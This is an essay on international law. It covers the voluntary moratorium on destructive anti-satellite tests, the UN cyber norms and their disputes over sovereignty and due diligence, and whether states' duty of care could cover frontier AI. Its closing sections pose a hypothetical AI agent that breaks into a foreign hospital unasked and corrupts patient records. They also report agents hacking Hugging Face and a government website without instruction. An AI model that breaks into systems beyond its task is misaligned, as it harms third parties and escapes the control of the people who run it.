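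The UN General Assembly's *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing* (2022), or resolution 77/41, called on all states to make the same commitment not to conduct such tests. It passed on 7 December 2022 by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions and 20 members not voting. China and Russia voted against, along with Belarus, Bolivia, the Central African Republic, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua and Syria, according to *U.N. Approves Resolution Not to Conduct Destructive ASAT Tests*. India abstained. Of the four countries that had destroyed a satellite with a missile, only the United States voted in favour.

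That is a serious weakness, because these four are the most obvious specially affected states. Most of the others that made the promise have never had a weapon to test, so their restraint is poor evidence of a custom. A few do have missile defenses, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026) explains that the technology for shooting down missiles overlaps heavily with that for shooting down satellites. Japan operates long-range interceptors of the type that the United States used against a satellite in 2008, so its restraint is better evidence than, for example, Austria's.

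There is little opinio juris either. In a statement to the UN's space committee, the United States called destructive anti-satellite missile tests an "intentional and irresponsible hazard to spaceflight safety". Lithuania's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Lithuania commits not to conduct destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile tests* calls them "destabilizing and irresponsible". Both statements criticise the tests without accusing anyone of breaking a customary rule. The resolution also provides little evidence of opinio juris, because asking states to promise something suggests that they are not yet obliged to do it.

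The promise is also narrow. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) pointed out that its wording still allows a country to develop the missiles and test them without destroying anything. The promise suits the United States, which depends heavily on satellites and already has interceptors it could use against them. Russia and China say they would prefer a treaty against placing weapons in orbit, which would restrict American plans for space-based missile defence. Russia also has its own pledge not to be the first to place weapons in space. The Secure World Foundation counted 37 states behind it in October 2025, almost exactly as many as had joined the American pledge. An article in the Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* argues that each side offers a binding rule only where it would give up little it values.

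By late 2026 the American promise still stood, but it had not become law even in the United States. The Lowy Institute article describes it as a promise any administration can drop. Congress had prohibited such tests by statute in 1985, for as long as the Soviet Union also refrained. Two resolutions supporting the 2022 UN vote lapsed without creating any obligation. In October 2025, the United States (2025) urged the UN to move beyond its "narrow focus" on legally binding measures against weapons in space. In July 2026 it told a UN working group that it preferred voluntary rules, and listed seven proposals for responsible behaviour, none of which mentioned the test pledge. Other states at the same talks called for a legally binding ban, while some objected that a rule about tests would not restrict building or using the weapons.

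Relations between states in space have meanwhile become more hostile. In September 2026, the American air force secretary announced that the United States had fielded weapons in space (Catalini 2026, *US acknowledges for the first time that it has deployed weapons*). This did not break the promise, which covers only missile tests, but it made wider agreement less likely. *Space security governance* (Raju 2026) describes UN talks that have been deadlocked for decades over which weapons to prohibit and how to check compliance.

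The test moratorium involved few capable actors, conduct that anyone with good radar could detect, and a rule that fits in one sentence. But it lacked aligned interests and the consent of the leading powers, and after more than four years it is still a voluntary promise. Chile and Peru's claim to the waters above the seabed lacked the same two things. These three or four cases suggest, though they cannot prove, that having few actors, visible conduct and a simple rule does not help much when the states that matter most want different things.

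### How frontier AI compares

Few actors can build frontier AI, which would help custom form quickly. Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, so those two governments would have as much influence over a rule as the two space powers had in 1963. But the space powers owned their rockets, whereas private companies build most frontier models. The space principles require states to authorise and supervise private activity, and states could do the same for AI, but they would need to know much more about their companies' work than most governments do now. AI capability can also spread faster than space capability did, because once a company publishes the files needed to run a model, people in any country can copy them.

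The conduct that AI rules would cover is much harder to see. Other governments know when a company releases a model, but not whether it tested the model properly or ignored what it found. A government can also keep quiet about an AI incident, and the wreckage from a drone strike may not show whether a person or a program chose the target. Even in space, governments are becoming more secretive. *Russia tells the UN it will no longer report its military satellites* (Gohd, 2026) describes the end of a reporting practice of about fifty years. Days later, an American admiral accused China of using a weapon from space for the first time and trying to conceal it, according to *U.S. and Chinese space weapons tests raise arms control stakes* (Arete News, 2026). Radar can still track satellites, but there is no comparable way to watch a safety test in a data centre.

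Governments' interests are only partly aligned. The candidate rules on testing, disclosure and weapons would each burden the governments that complied, and those governments might worry that their rivals were not complying. Testing delays products. Disclosure is embarrassing, although every government would like to receive warnings from the others. The countries with the best autonomous weapons would give up the most by agreeing not to use them against people. Governments' interests are probably closest on biological weapons, because a model that helped a terrorist start a pandemic would endanger the country that built it as well as everyone else. A testing rule limited to that danger would have a better chance of becoming custom than one covering every severe risk.

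"Test frontier models before release" is as short as the rule on outer space, but governments would have to agree on which models count as frontier and what makes a test good enough. They never settled where space begins, but the rule on outer space worked because every satellite was clearly in space. An AI rule could also work with a somewhat vague boundary if there were models that everyone agreed it covered. But the boundary would keep moving, since a model that is among the most capable one year may be ordinary the next.

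The attitude of the leading powers may matter most. The United States has promoted restraint in anti-satellite testing for years but has preferred to keep it voluntary. It or China could do the same with AI, encouraging safety tests everywhere while denying that anyone has a legal duty to carry them out. Other states' silence would not count as acceptance of such a duty, because a company testing a model at home, unlike a satellite passing overhead, gives them nothing to protest about. For AI rules to develop as the space rules did in 1963, American and Chinese representatives would probably have to describe them as existing law, as Stevenson did.

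## Why have cyber norms mostly stayed non-binding?

Governments have discussed network security at the United Nations since the late 1990s. They agree that international law covers what states do to one another online, but they have made their most specific expectations voluntary norms. Cyber operations are in some ways a closer parallel to frontier AI than satellites are, because in both fields outsiders struggle to see who did what and private companies own much of the technology.

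### From experts' reports to a permanent forum

The first important agreement came in 2013 from a Group of Governmental Experts, a UN committee whose fifteen members then included the United States, Russia and China. According to *International law*, a chapter of a history of the UN talks (Gronke and Steinbrecher, 2026), this group was the first to recognise explicitly that international law, particularly the UN Charter, applies to states' use of information technology. The group did not settle how it applies, and governments have argued about that ever since.

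A second group, with experts from twenty countries, drew up eleven norms two years later. In the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015), they recommended that states should:

- (a) cooperate to make information technology more secure and prevent harmful practices;
- (b) consider all the relevant information about an incident, including how hard it is to identify the source;
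- (c) not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts;
- (d) consider how best to share information and prosecute terrorists and criminals;
- (e) respect human rights online, including privacy and free expression;
- (f) not intentionally damage critical infrastructure, such as power grids, in violation of their legal obligations;
- (g) protect their own critical infrastructure;
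- (h) respond to appropriate requests for help from a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack;
- (i) take reasonable steps to secure supply chains and try to stop malicious tools from spreading;
- (j) encourage people to report software vulnerabilities responsibly;
- (k) not attack another state's computer emergency teams, or use their own teams for attacks.

The next group failed to agree on a report in 2017, partly because its members disagreed about how international law applies. Cuba objected publicly that invoking self-defence and the law of war would help justify military action online. The General Assembly then set up another expert group and, in parallel, an open-ended working group that every UN member could join. Both reached consensus in 2021. The working group's report was less detailed but carried more political weight, because the whole UN membership had approved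 it. It reaffirmed the eleven norms but still described them as voluntary. The General Assembly called on states to be guided by both reports.

A second open-ended working group met from 2021 to July 2025 and decided by consensus, so any government could block a sentence it disliked. International law became the most divisive item on the agenda, according to the Stimson Center, an American research institute. Global Partners Digital (2025), which campaigns for human rights online, reported that successive drafts lost their references to humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict. It also reported that the chair had cut the language reaffirming that international law applies, but the adopted text still contains it. On humanitarian law, that text mostly repeats a cautious passage from 2021.

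A permanent forum called the Global Mechanism succeeded the working group. It held its first substantive session in July 2026, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, scheduled the first meetings of the forum's specialist groups for 7 to 11 December.

### States chose the word "voluntary"

The 2015 report of the UN Group of Governmental Experts describes its norms as "recommendations for consideration by States for voluntary, non-binding norms, rules or principles". It adds that the norms are not meant to prohibit anything that international law otherwise allows. A government that ignores a norm may therefore face criticism, but it breaks the law only if it also violates a binding rule. Norm (f), for example, covers damage to infrastructure only where the damage already violates a state's obligations under international law.

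Ten years later, negotiators kept the same separation. The UN General Assembly's *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025) has one chapter on norms and another on international law. Under the norms, states "should not" knowingly allow others to misuse their territory, while under international law they "must not" intervene in another state's internal affairs. The report describes legal obligations as binding and the norms as "additional specific guidance".

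The space declaration of 1963 also used the word "should", but the American representative described its principles as existing law. In the cyber talks, governments instead wrote into the text itself that the norms were not law. Because the whole UN membership approved that wording, even perfect compliance with the norms would be weak evidence of *opinio juris*.

States chose voluntary norms mainly because they disagreed about whether a treaty was needed. Gronke and Steinbrecher describe one group, including the European Union's members, Japan, South Korea and Israel, that considers existing law sufficient. Another group, including Russia, China, Iran, Cuba and Pakistan, wants new legally binding rules, and several of its members doubt that existing law, especially humanitarian law, applies as fully as the first group believes. A few states, such as Brazil and the Philippines, think that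 discussing existing law could eventually lead to a treaty. Voluntary norms let both groups endorse specific restraints without giving up their positions on a treaty.

In July 2026, states still disagreed about whether to negotiate a binding agreement. Russia's delegation particularly emphasized legally binding agreements, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by NAMIB, a Russian information-security association. South Korea argued that existing law was sufficient and that states should not negotiate a new instrument, according to the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate on international law.

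Smaller countries had a more practical objection. Kiribati, with about 120,000 people, had sent three delegates, and the official who would draft its legal position was also responsible for much of its cybersecurity. The country had just spent three years helping to negotiate a UN convention on cybercrime, and its delegate said its networks were no better defended. Kiribati wanted help understanding its existing obligations before taking on new ones, which it did not oppose in principle.

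### Can a cyber operation violate sovereignty?

Even governments that consider existing law sufficient disagree about what it prohibits. Everyone accepts sovereignty, meaning a state's authority over its own territory, but governments dispute whether it is itself a rule that a cyber operation can break or only a principle from which narrower rules follow.

The best-known of those narrower rules is the ban on intervention, which forbids a state from coercing another in matters the other is entitled to decide for itself, such as its elections or economic policy. Suppose a foreign intelligence service disables a shipping company's computers for two days and demands nothing. The attack may violate neither the ban on intervention nor the ban on force, because it injured no one and did not obviously coerce the government. It can still be unlawful if sovereignty is a separate rule.

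Whether an act is unlawful or merely unfriendly affects how the victim may respond. A state can respond to an unlawful act with countermeasures, which would normally be illegal but are permitted within limits to make the offender stop. If the act is merely unfriendly, the state can use only lawful responses, such as expelling diplomats.

In a speech in London in May 2018, Jeremy Wright, the United Kingdom's attorney general, said he was not persuaded that sovereignty specifically prohibits any cyber activity beyond what the ban on intervention already covers. Of a separate rule based on sovereignty, he said "there is no such rule as a matter of current international law". Britain repeated this position in 2021.

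France took the opposite view in a 2019 paper from its armed forces ministry. It maintained that a state can violate French sovereignty by penetrating French computer systems without permission, or by using digital means to produce effects on French territory. Germany and the Netherlands are among the other countries that treat sovereignty as a rule, though Germany excludes operations with negligible effects.

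The African Union went further than Germany in its 2024 common position. It considers it unlawful for a state to access computer infrastructure in another state's territory without authorisation, however little harm this causes. The European Union's members also adopted a common understanding that year, in which they treat sovereignty as a rule that cyber operations can violate.

The US position has been closer to Britain's. In 2020 Paul Ney, the Defense Department's chief lawyer, argued that there was too little consistent state practice, followed out of a sense of legal obligation, to conclude that custom generally prohibits cyber operations in another state's territory without its consent. He pointed out that many governments had stayed publicly silent about countless known intrusions.

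This dispute is over whether an old rule automatically covers a new technology. Supporters of the French view can point to the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, in which the International Court of Justice held that the British navy had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping for mines in its waters. The Court did not require proof that Britain had coerced Albania. They argue that if sovereignty protects territory against uninvited ships, it also protects the computers on that territory.

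Sceptics answer that rules developed for physical domains, such as shipping, may not apply in the same way online. Israel told the July 2026 session that states should not presume they do, particularly if the practice and opinio juris behind those rules concerned activities specific to those domains. It noted that data can cross many jurisdictions instantly, over largely private infrastructure. On this argument, a lawyer needs evidence of practice and opinio juris from cyberspace itself.

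The sceptics' argument is strongest against the African Union's version of the rule. Many states spy through computer networks, and their victims seldom claim that the spying itself violates international law, so a rule against every unauthorised login would conflict with much of what states do. A narrower rule has a better chance of becoming binding. Costa Rica told the same session that a cyber operation can be legally significant if it causes physical damage, stops something from working or interferes with functions that belong to the government. But governments that endorse "sovereignty" support rules of different breadth, so counting them overstates how many agree on any particular prohibition.

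The 2025 final report slightly supports the French position. In it, states agreed by consensus that a cyber operation too mild to count as force can still, in some circumstances, conflict with other legal principles, such as sovereignty and the ban on intervention. Listing the two separately suggests that an operation could violate sovereignty without being an intervention. But the wording refers to principles rather than rules and gives no threshold, so Britain could easily read it as consistent with its own view.

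### Is due diligence online a duty or a norm?

Norm (c), on misuse of territory, raises a related problem because it closely resembles an existing legal duty but uses "should" in place of an obligation. In *Corfu Channel*, the Court also held that states must not knowingly allow their territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states, an obligation lawyers usually discuss as due diligence.

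In a 2021 statement, Britain reasoned that because states had called due diligence a non-binding norm, there was not yet enough state practice to establish it as a customary duty specific to cyberspace. The United States wrote the same year that it had not found the state practice and opinio juris to support a general obligation. New Zealand and Israel have expressed similar doubts.

France, Germany, Japan and Estonia are among the states that consider due diligence binding online, as does the African Union. At the July 2026 session, Estonia called it an obligation, and the European Union listed it among the principles and rules of international law that apply to cyberspace. South Africa started from the norm's wording, "should not knowingly allow", and concluded that a state notified of harmful activity coming from its territory must take reasonable steps to deal with it.

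The British inference works only if no legal duty existed before the norm. The 2025 report repeats an older agreement that norms do not replace or alter obligations under international law, so if the duty in *Corfu Channel* already covered cyber operations, states did not remove it by restating it as a norm. If it did not, their preference for "should" is reasonable evidence that they had not yet accepted such a duty. Settling the dispute therefore requires first determining how far the general duty extends.

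Governments also have practical reasons to be cautious. Attackers route operations through computers in third countries, often without the owners noticing, so a country with many data centres could receive frequent complaints. A duty limited to what a state knows about and can reasonably do would not require it to guarantee that its networks are free of malicious activity, but other governments could still cite that duty to demand an explanation.

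### What the count of national positions means

States have published far more legal opinions about cyberspace than they had when Wright spoke. Estonia issued its first national position in 2019 and was reviewing it for the third time in July 2026. Italy published its position in 2021 and was planning an update, and South Korea published one in July 2025. At the July 2026 session, the European Union and Estonia both said over 100 states had set out their views, individually or collectively. That is a majority of the UN's 193 members.

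The two collective statements, from the African Union (54 UN members) and the European Union (27), cover 81 states, most of the total. A collective position is evidence of what its members accept, but a short text agreed among dozens of governments may conceal their differences. South Africa, for example, told the session that its national position was still developing.

The positions count as evidence of opinio juris because governments published them as statements of law. They are most useful when they are clear on a specific question. Affirming that the UN Charter applies online adds little, since nearly every state accepts this. When a government explains which kinds of intrusion it considers illegal, it tells other states what it would object to, and perhaps what it would have to stop doing itself.

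### What governments say after an attack

A better test is whether governments use their legal positions when they are attacked. Efrony and Shany (2018), in *A Rule Book on the Shelf?*, studied eleven cyber operations to see whether states were accepting the rules of the *Tallinn Manual*. The manual is a guide to the law on cyber operations, written by experts whom a NATO-affiliated centre in Tallinn, Estonia, had invited. The 2013 edition mainly covered war. The 2017 edition has 154 rules, also covers peacetime, and treats both sovereignty and due diligence as binding.

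All eleven operations took place after the manual's first edition. Efrony and Shany compared the public record of each one, including how the states involved responded, with the manual's rules. They concluded that it was unclear whether states were ready to accept the rules, and that states' interest in legal certainty was uneven.

Efrony and Shany identified three patterns. Governments treated international law as optional, invoking it in some cases and not in others. They worked on parallel tracks, expressing some responses in legal terms and keeping others outside the law altogether. They also enforced rules by degrees, adjusting their response to the attack instead of treating every violation alike. Efrony and Shany thought, however, that states might come to view the rules more favourably as they found that they needed to coordinate their responses.

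The 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, which destroyed data and leaked private emails, is typical. The United States blamed North Korea and imposed sanctions, but President Obama called the attack "cyber vandalism", which is not a category of international law. Eleven prominent cases cannot represent all cyber operations. Governments may also have made legal arguments in private, but these count towards a custom only if other states learn of them.

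In *Beyond Naming and Shaming* (2020), a study of public accusations, Martha Finnemore and Duncan Hollis also noted how seldom accusers relied on international law. But they were more hopeful about the long run, arguing that repeated accusations can help create rules by showing what states condemn and how others react.

The voluntary norms gave governments an agreed way to condemn an attack without making a legal claim, and a later case suggests that they may even have displaced legal language. In 2022, the United States blamed Iran for a cyberattack that had shut down Albanian government services. In a statement, the White House criticised Iran for disregarding "norms of responsible peacetime State behavior in cyberspace", including the one on critical infrastructure, but did not name a rule of international law that Iran had broken.

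### Secrecy, attribution and deliberate ambiguity

Many cyber operations stay secret, so they cannot contribute to a custom. When one is discovered, the state responsible usually denies it. The Court reasoned in *Nicaragua* that a state confirms the rule against force when it pleads self-defence. Denying the act altogether has no such effect. Russia denied responsibility for NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world in 2017, so it never had to argue whether such an attack was lawful.

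Victims also have difficulty with attribution, the legal test for treating an act as the act of a state. Investigators may trace an attack to a group of hackers without being able to prove that a government directed them. A government with better evidence may keep it secret to protect the spies or technical methods that produced it. A government can also be confident enough to name the culprit publicly but unable to prove its case in law. At the July 2026 session, Costa Rica asked states to distinguish between technical, political and legal attribution.

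A victim may stay silent because it does not know who was responsible or because it uses the same methods itself, so its silence does not show that it considers the attack lawful. The silence that Ney described therefore cannot establish a right to hack. Ney did not need to establish one, however, because whoever asserts a customary prohibition must prove it, and silence leaves it unproven.

Some of the ambiguity is probably deliberate. A country with skilled hackers may want to remain free to use them, and if it said publicly and precisely what is illegal, others could judge its own operations by that standard. Britain was unusually candid in rejecting a sovereignty rule, which left its agencies with more legal freedom abroad but gave Britain less protection at home.

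### The case that law is slowly forming

Supporters of the legal process argue that this account is out of date. Efrony and Shany studied a period when hardly any government had published a detailed position. Estonia told the July 2026 session that the positions of over 100 countries confirm that various rules of international law restrict malicious cyber activity by states. In its 2025 report, the UN also encourages governments to publish their "State practice" as well as their views, which would provide evidence that has been missing.

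Expert work supports this process by giving governments something specific to accept or reject. Dozens of states commented on drafts of the second *Tallinn Manual*, and many national positions answer questions it raised. The Oxford Process, which scholars at the University of Oxford began with Microsoft's support in 2020, produces narrower, short statements signed by international lawyers. These set out the rules protecting particular targets, starting with hospitals and vaccine research during the Covid-19 pandemic. The UN General Assembly's 2025 report acknowledges that experts' studies and opinions may help states develop common understandings.

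Experts' writings may help a court identify a rule, but they cannot create customary law. The *Tallinn Manual* calls sovereignty a binding rule, and a year after the second edition Britain replied that no such rule existed. The manual still prompted a leading cyber power to state its position, which is useful evidence even though it counts against the rule.

The optimists are right that opinio juris has become easier to find, at least for a rule that prohibits seriously damaging operations as violations of sovereignty, but they have less evidence of state practice. New Zealand acknowledged in July that states agree coercive cyber operations are unlawful but have not settled when an operation becomes coercive. Israel went further and argued that states' views diverge so widely that presenting a given position as existing law requires great care. The evidence for a customary rule would be much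 stronger if several governments responded to the next major attack by naming the rule it violated, and if the accused state disputed the facts or claimed an exception instead of rejecting the rule.

### Which of these obstacles apply to AI?

Governments could easily repeat the cyber negotiators' wording when they write AI norms. A declaration that asks for "voluntary" testing of frontier models may attract more signatures, but opponents of a legal duty to test could later cite that word as evidence against one, as Britain did with due diligence. Governments could also easily adapt Israel's argument about physical domains. They could accept a general duty to prevent harm to their neighbours but deny that it requires anything specific of AI developers until enough states have applied it to them.

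Secrecy would be a serious problem for the candidate disclosure rule. A government that learns of a dangerous incident inside an AI company can keep quiet, and other states may never know it happened. Secrecy would also affect the weapons rule, since armies rarely publish how their targeting software works. Attribution could become harder if an AI agent breaks into a foreign network, because investigators would have to establish who was running the agent and whether anyone had told it to break in. If nobody acting for a state had given that instruction, the attack might not be legally attributable to any state. The victim would then have to rely on due diligence, a duty governments already disagree about.

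The candidate testing rule avoids most of these problems. It concerns how a state regulates companies under its authority, so the evidence would consist largely of statutes, inspections and penalties, which governments have little reason to hide. It is also clear which country regulates a well-known developer, whereas a cyberattack has to be traced to a state. Governments benefit from hacking their rivals, which gives them a reason to resist clear rules, but they gain much less from letting their own companies release untested models. They do gain speed, and a government that fears losing a race with a rival may want to remain free to skip the tests.

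## Does existing customary law already bind states on AI?

Custom may already limit how governments handle AI, because states have a duty to take reasonable care that activities under their control do not seriously harm other states. If that duty covers AI, a government could break the law by ignoring a dangerous model, even though states had never accepted a rule specifically about AI. Just Security's *AI Governance in the Age of Uncertainty* argues that international law is "technology neutral", so its general rules also apply to new inventions. For example, the International Court of Justice has applied the law of armed conflict to every kind of weapon, including kinds that did not exist when states first accepted the rules.

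This argument relies mainly on four decisions, about a smelter, a minefield, a riverside factory and the climate.

### From smelter fumes to greenhouse gases

In the 1920s and 1930s, a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, released sulphur dioxide that drifted across the border and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. Canada and the United States sent the dispute to arbitrators, who ruled in the 1941 *Trail Smelter* award that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. This rule applied only if the injury was serious and was shown by clear and convincing evidence. The arbitrators held Canada responsible for the smelter's conduct, although a private company ran it, and imposed emission limits.

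The Trail Smelter award is famous but narrow. Canada had already agreed by treaty to pay for earlier damage, and the arbitrators did not examine how carefully Canada had supervised the smelting company. They also relied heavily on US Supreme Court decisions about pollution between American states, which are poor evidence of what governments worldwide accepted.

In *Corfu Channel* (1949), Albania's responsibility depended on what its government knew. In October 1946, mines in Albanian waters damaged two British destroyers and killed 44 sailors. The International Court of Justice could not establish who had laid them. It held that Albania's control of its waters did not by itself prove that it knew about the mines, but inferred that knowledge from other evidence, including Albania's close watch on the strait. Albanian officers had almost two hours to warn the ships after sighting them, and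 did nothing. The Court held Albania responsible, relying partly on the duty of states not to knowingly let anyone use their territory to violate other states' rights.

In *Pulp Mills* (2010), the Court held that a state must use all the means at its disposal to avoid significant environmental damage to another state. It must pass laws, enforce them and supervise private operators. It must also assess the environmental impact of any planned industrial project that might cause significant harm across a border. The case concerned two pulp mills that Uruguay had authorised on a river it shares with Argentina. The Court found that Uruguay had broken its treaty obligations by not informing Argentina properly before authorising the mills, but that Argentina had not shown that Uruguay failed to take due care against pollution.

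The Court described the duty in much more detail in a July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, which the American Society of International Law counted as only the fifth unanimous advisory opinion in the Court's history. Some governments had argued that the duty covered only direct harm across a border, not a global process to which every country contributes. The Court rejected that argument and held that the duty also protects the climate and binds all states, including those outside the climate treaties.

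Under the opinion, due diligence requires a government to have laws and a working system of enforcement that covers companies. It must also actively look for scientific information about the risk, take account of international standards and act on plausible signs of danger without waiting for full certainty. The standard rises with the likelihood and seriousness of the harm, and a capable state must do more than a poor one. A state breaks the law if it fails to take the measures within its power, but not merely because harm occurs.

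For climate change, the Court called this standard "stringent". Penelope Ridings, who is leading a new study of due diligence for the International Law Commission, noted that the Court did not explain what a stringent standard requires beyond an ordinary one (Ridings 2025, in *Due Diligence in International Law*). The judges applied the stringent standard because science had established the risk beyond dispute, and they cited the reports of the UN's climate panel. No body of evidence on AI risk has that standing. The UN has created a 40-member scientific panel on AI, and its reports could eventually make it harder for governments to say they did not know about a risk.

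### Why a state can answer for a company

A state is responsible only for conduct that international law attributes to it. The acts of its ministries, courts and armed forces always count as its own. A private company's acts usually do not, unless the government directed or controlled them, gave the company the public powers it was exercising, or later adopted them as its own. Licensing an AI developer or buying its products is not enough to attribute the developer's acts to the state.

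In the climate case, some governments argued that they could not be responsible for emissions from private companies. The Court answered that states have a duty to regulate those companies, so the relevant conduct is the state's own failure to do so. Legislatures and regulators are part of the state, so their failure to pass or enforce laws counts as the state's conduct, and nobody has to prove that the company was acting for the government.

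The Court had reasoned similarly about the American embassy in Tehran, which militants seized in November 1979. It found that the initial attack was not Iran's act, because nothing showed that the militants were acting for the state. Iran had still broken the law, because its authorities knew the embassy was in danger, had the means to protect it and failed to act.

Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* lists attribution among the gaps in international accountability, since the actions of AI agents "are not directly attributable to a state". This gap rules out a claim that the state itself carried out a company agent's attack, but not a claim that the state failed to supervise the company. Schmid and Erceiş, who study how states discuss attribution in such cases, assume that international law requires governments to take some measures against harm from private actors, including online.

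If a government agency runs the agent itself, attribution is much easier, but the agency may not have intended any harm. *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty* (2026), a post by Tsvetelina van Benthem on the blog EJIL: Talk!, discusses a case in which a state uses a model to defend its networks and the model attacks another country's systems without its operators' knowledge. Van Benthem asks whether the obligation to respect sovereignty depends on intent or some other state of mind. If it does, the state could have a defence to a claim that it violated sovereignty, even though the agent was its own, but it might still have been careless in deploying the agent.

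### An AI agent breaks into a hospital

Suppose a company in Country A runs an AI agent on servers there, and a customer asks it to compile figures on hospital waiting times. The agent finds a security flaw at a public hospital in Country B, breaks in to get the data and corrupts the patient records. For two days the hospital cancels operations and turns ambulances away, and a patient dies on the longer journey to another hospital. Neither the customer nor anyone at the company told the agent to break in. Has Country A broken international law?

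**Knowledge.** The case against Country A is strongest if Country B telephoned on the first morning with the server's address and Country A did nothing. This resembles *Corfu Channel*, where the authorities knew of the danger and still had time to act. If no one told Country A, the server's location would not prove that it knew. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, cites a 2021 report in which UN experts applied the voluntary cyber norm to states that are aware of an operation or have received good-faith notice of it. The experts did not expect governments to monitor everything on their networks.

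Country A might also be at fault for not knowing about the risk. Mario Oyarzábal, a member of the International Law Commission, points out that due diligence has historically covered what a vigilant government ought to have known, and that better technology raises this standard (Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*). If the company had reported a similar break-in to Country A's regulator a month earlier, the government could hardly claim it was unaware of the risk.

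**Foreseeability.** Country A could not have predicted that this agent would attack this hospital, but it would be enough if it could have foreseen that agents might break into outside systems. A government could reasonably have doubted this a few years ago, but that would be hard by late 2026. Van Benthem lists several incidents that came to light that year, including one in which OpenAI agents compromised the AI company Hugging Face and another in which an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website without being instructed to. *AI accountability*, published in the International Bar Association's IBA Global Insight, reports that Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models hacked other organisations during tests.

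A state's duty depends on its capacity to act. Country A could order a company on its territory to switch off the agent. If someone had instead downloaded a model and was running it on an untraceable laptop, the authorities might have been unable to find it in time. A small country that hosts a data centre but has no AI specialists would owe less than the United States or China, but it would still have to do what it could, such as passing on Country B's warning to the data centre's owner.

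Another state might also have had the power to prevent the attack. If the developer is in Country C, Country A can stop the servers, but Country C is better placed to make the developer test the model before release. Each state would be responsible for failing to take the steps it could have taken itself.

*Trail Smelter* required serious injury, and the environmental cases require a risk of significant harm. A death and two days without emergency care would probably be serious enough. If the agent had only copied a list of visiting hours, Country B would have little basis for a complaint, even though the break-in would have been just as unauthorised. Governments have not agreed on how much harm creates a duty online, so cases between these extremes are uncertain.

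**Reasonable measures.** After the telephone call, Country A should contact the company, have the agent stopped and make sure the company keeps its logs. The measures it should have taken beforehand are more debatable. *Governing AI Agents Globally* recommends testing before and after release, limits on what agents can do, and human oversight of high-stakes decisions. Luo (2026) proposes due diligence as the legal framework and the regulation of computing power as the practical means. For example, a government could require data centres to identify customers who rent large numbers of AI chips and to report suspicious ones.

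Country A would therefore probably be in breach if it had ignored Country B's call, provided the duty applies to this kind of harm. Even without a call, its position would be weaker than it might expect if it had no rules for AI agents and had never looked into the risk. It would probably have a good defence if it had required serious tests, enforced that requirement, and the agent had passed.

Winning compensation would be harder than proving a breach. Country B would need to show a sufficiently direct and certain link between Country A's failure and the damage. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) distinguishes the factual question of whether the harm would have happened anyway from the legal question of whether the link is close enough to justify responsibility. In its 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide, the International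 Court of Justice found that Serbia had failed in its duty to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica, but awarded no compensation for this because no one had proved with enough certainty that Serbia could have averted it. Country B would have the same problem if the missing tests might not have revealed the agent's behaviour. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) finds that compensation and the allocation of liability for AI harm across borders remain underdeveloped.

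### How industry standards could matter

An industry standard cannot become custom merely because every developer follows it, but it can help a court decide whether a government took reasonable care. The International Court of Justice held in its climate opinion that states must take current standards into account. These can come from non-binding norms, including recommended technical practices where appropriate.

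In the hospital case, suppose most developers test their agents on computers cut off from the internet, and a published standard recommends this. The standard would be evidence that the risk was well known and that companies had an affordable way to reduce it. If Country A had required neither this precaution nor an alternative, it would have to explain why. But the binding obligation would still be the general duty of due diligence, so Country A could comply by choosing another method that worked as well. It couldn't do that if the standard itself were law.

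Governments have also endorsed guidance of their own. In January 2026, two OECD committees approved the *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (OECD (2026)). "Due diligence" here means how companies should manage their own risks, whereas the duty discussed in this section belongs to states. But a government that made its companies follow such guidance would have evidence that it had taken care.

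*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI standards carry legal force in the United States because courts there judge negligence by reasonable practice. Reasonable practice can be stricter than common practice. In the 1932 American case *The T.J. Hooper*, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that working radios could have warned them about. Few tugs had radios at the time, but the court still held the owners liable, reasoning that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An international court could likewise find that a government relied on an AI standard that was too weak.

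Companies help write many industry standards and have an interest in keeping them cheap to meet. A standard is therefore stronger evidence against a government that ignored it than in favour of one that followed it.

### Does the duty reach beyond pollution and mines?

Jack Kenny, a researcher at the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, makes the more basic objection that international law contains no general duty of due diligence from which lawyers can derive obligations for every activity (Kenny 2023). On his account, due diligence describes how carefully a state must carry out some other, specific obligation. In *Pulp Mills*, that obligation came from a river treaty and environmental custom. Kenny reads even *Corfu Channel* as resting on the right of ships to pass through Albanian waters. In the 2007 genocide judgment, the Court warned against treating its findings as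 a general rule for every duty to prevent something.

On this view, the climate opinion does not help much with AI, because it extends an environmental duty to the climate, which is part of the environment in a way that a hospital's computers are not. Oyarzábal similarly warned the International Law Commission in July 2026 against using environmental law as a template without checking which of its elements belong in other fields.

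Kenny is right that the cases do not establish a duty to prevent every kind of harm, but his reading of *Corfu Channel* is narrower than the judgment. The Court gave three grounds for Albania's obligation to warn the ships, and listed the duty not to knowingly allow harmful uses of territory separately from the freedom of maritime communication. Ridings reports that some states still treat this duty as a separate obligation, particularly in their positions on cyberspace. In a lecture for the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast, she asked whether the Court has made possible a general duty not to harm the rights and interests of other states, or has kept due diligence as a standard attached to other obligations.

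Even on the broader reading, the use of territory must be contrary to another state's rights. The rules between states do not bind the company that ran the agent, so lawyers usually ask whether the act would have been unlawful if Country A had done it. The answer depends on the unresolved dispute about sovereignty online. Governments that treat sovereignty as a binding rule could easily answer yes, because disabling a public hospital interferes with an essential service on Country B's territory. Britain doubts that such a rule exists, so it could answer that the break-in coerced no one and therefore violated no right.

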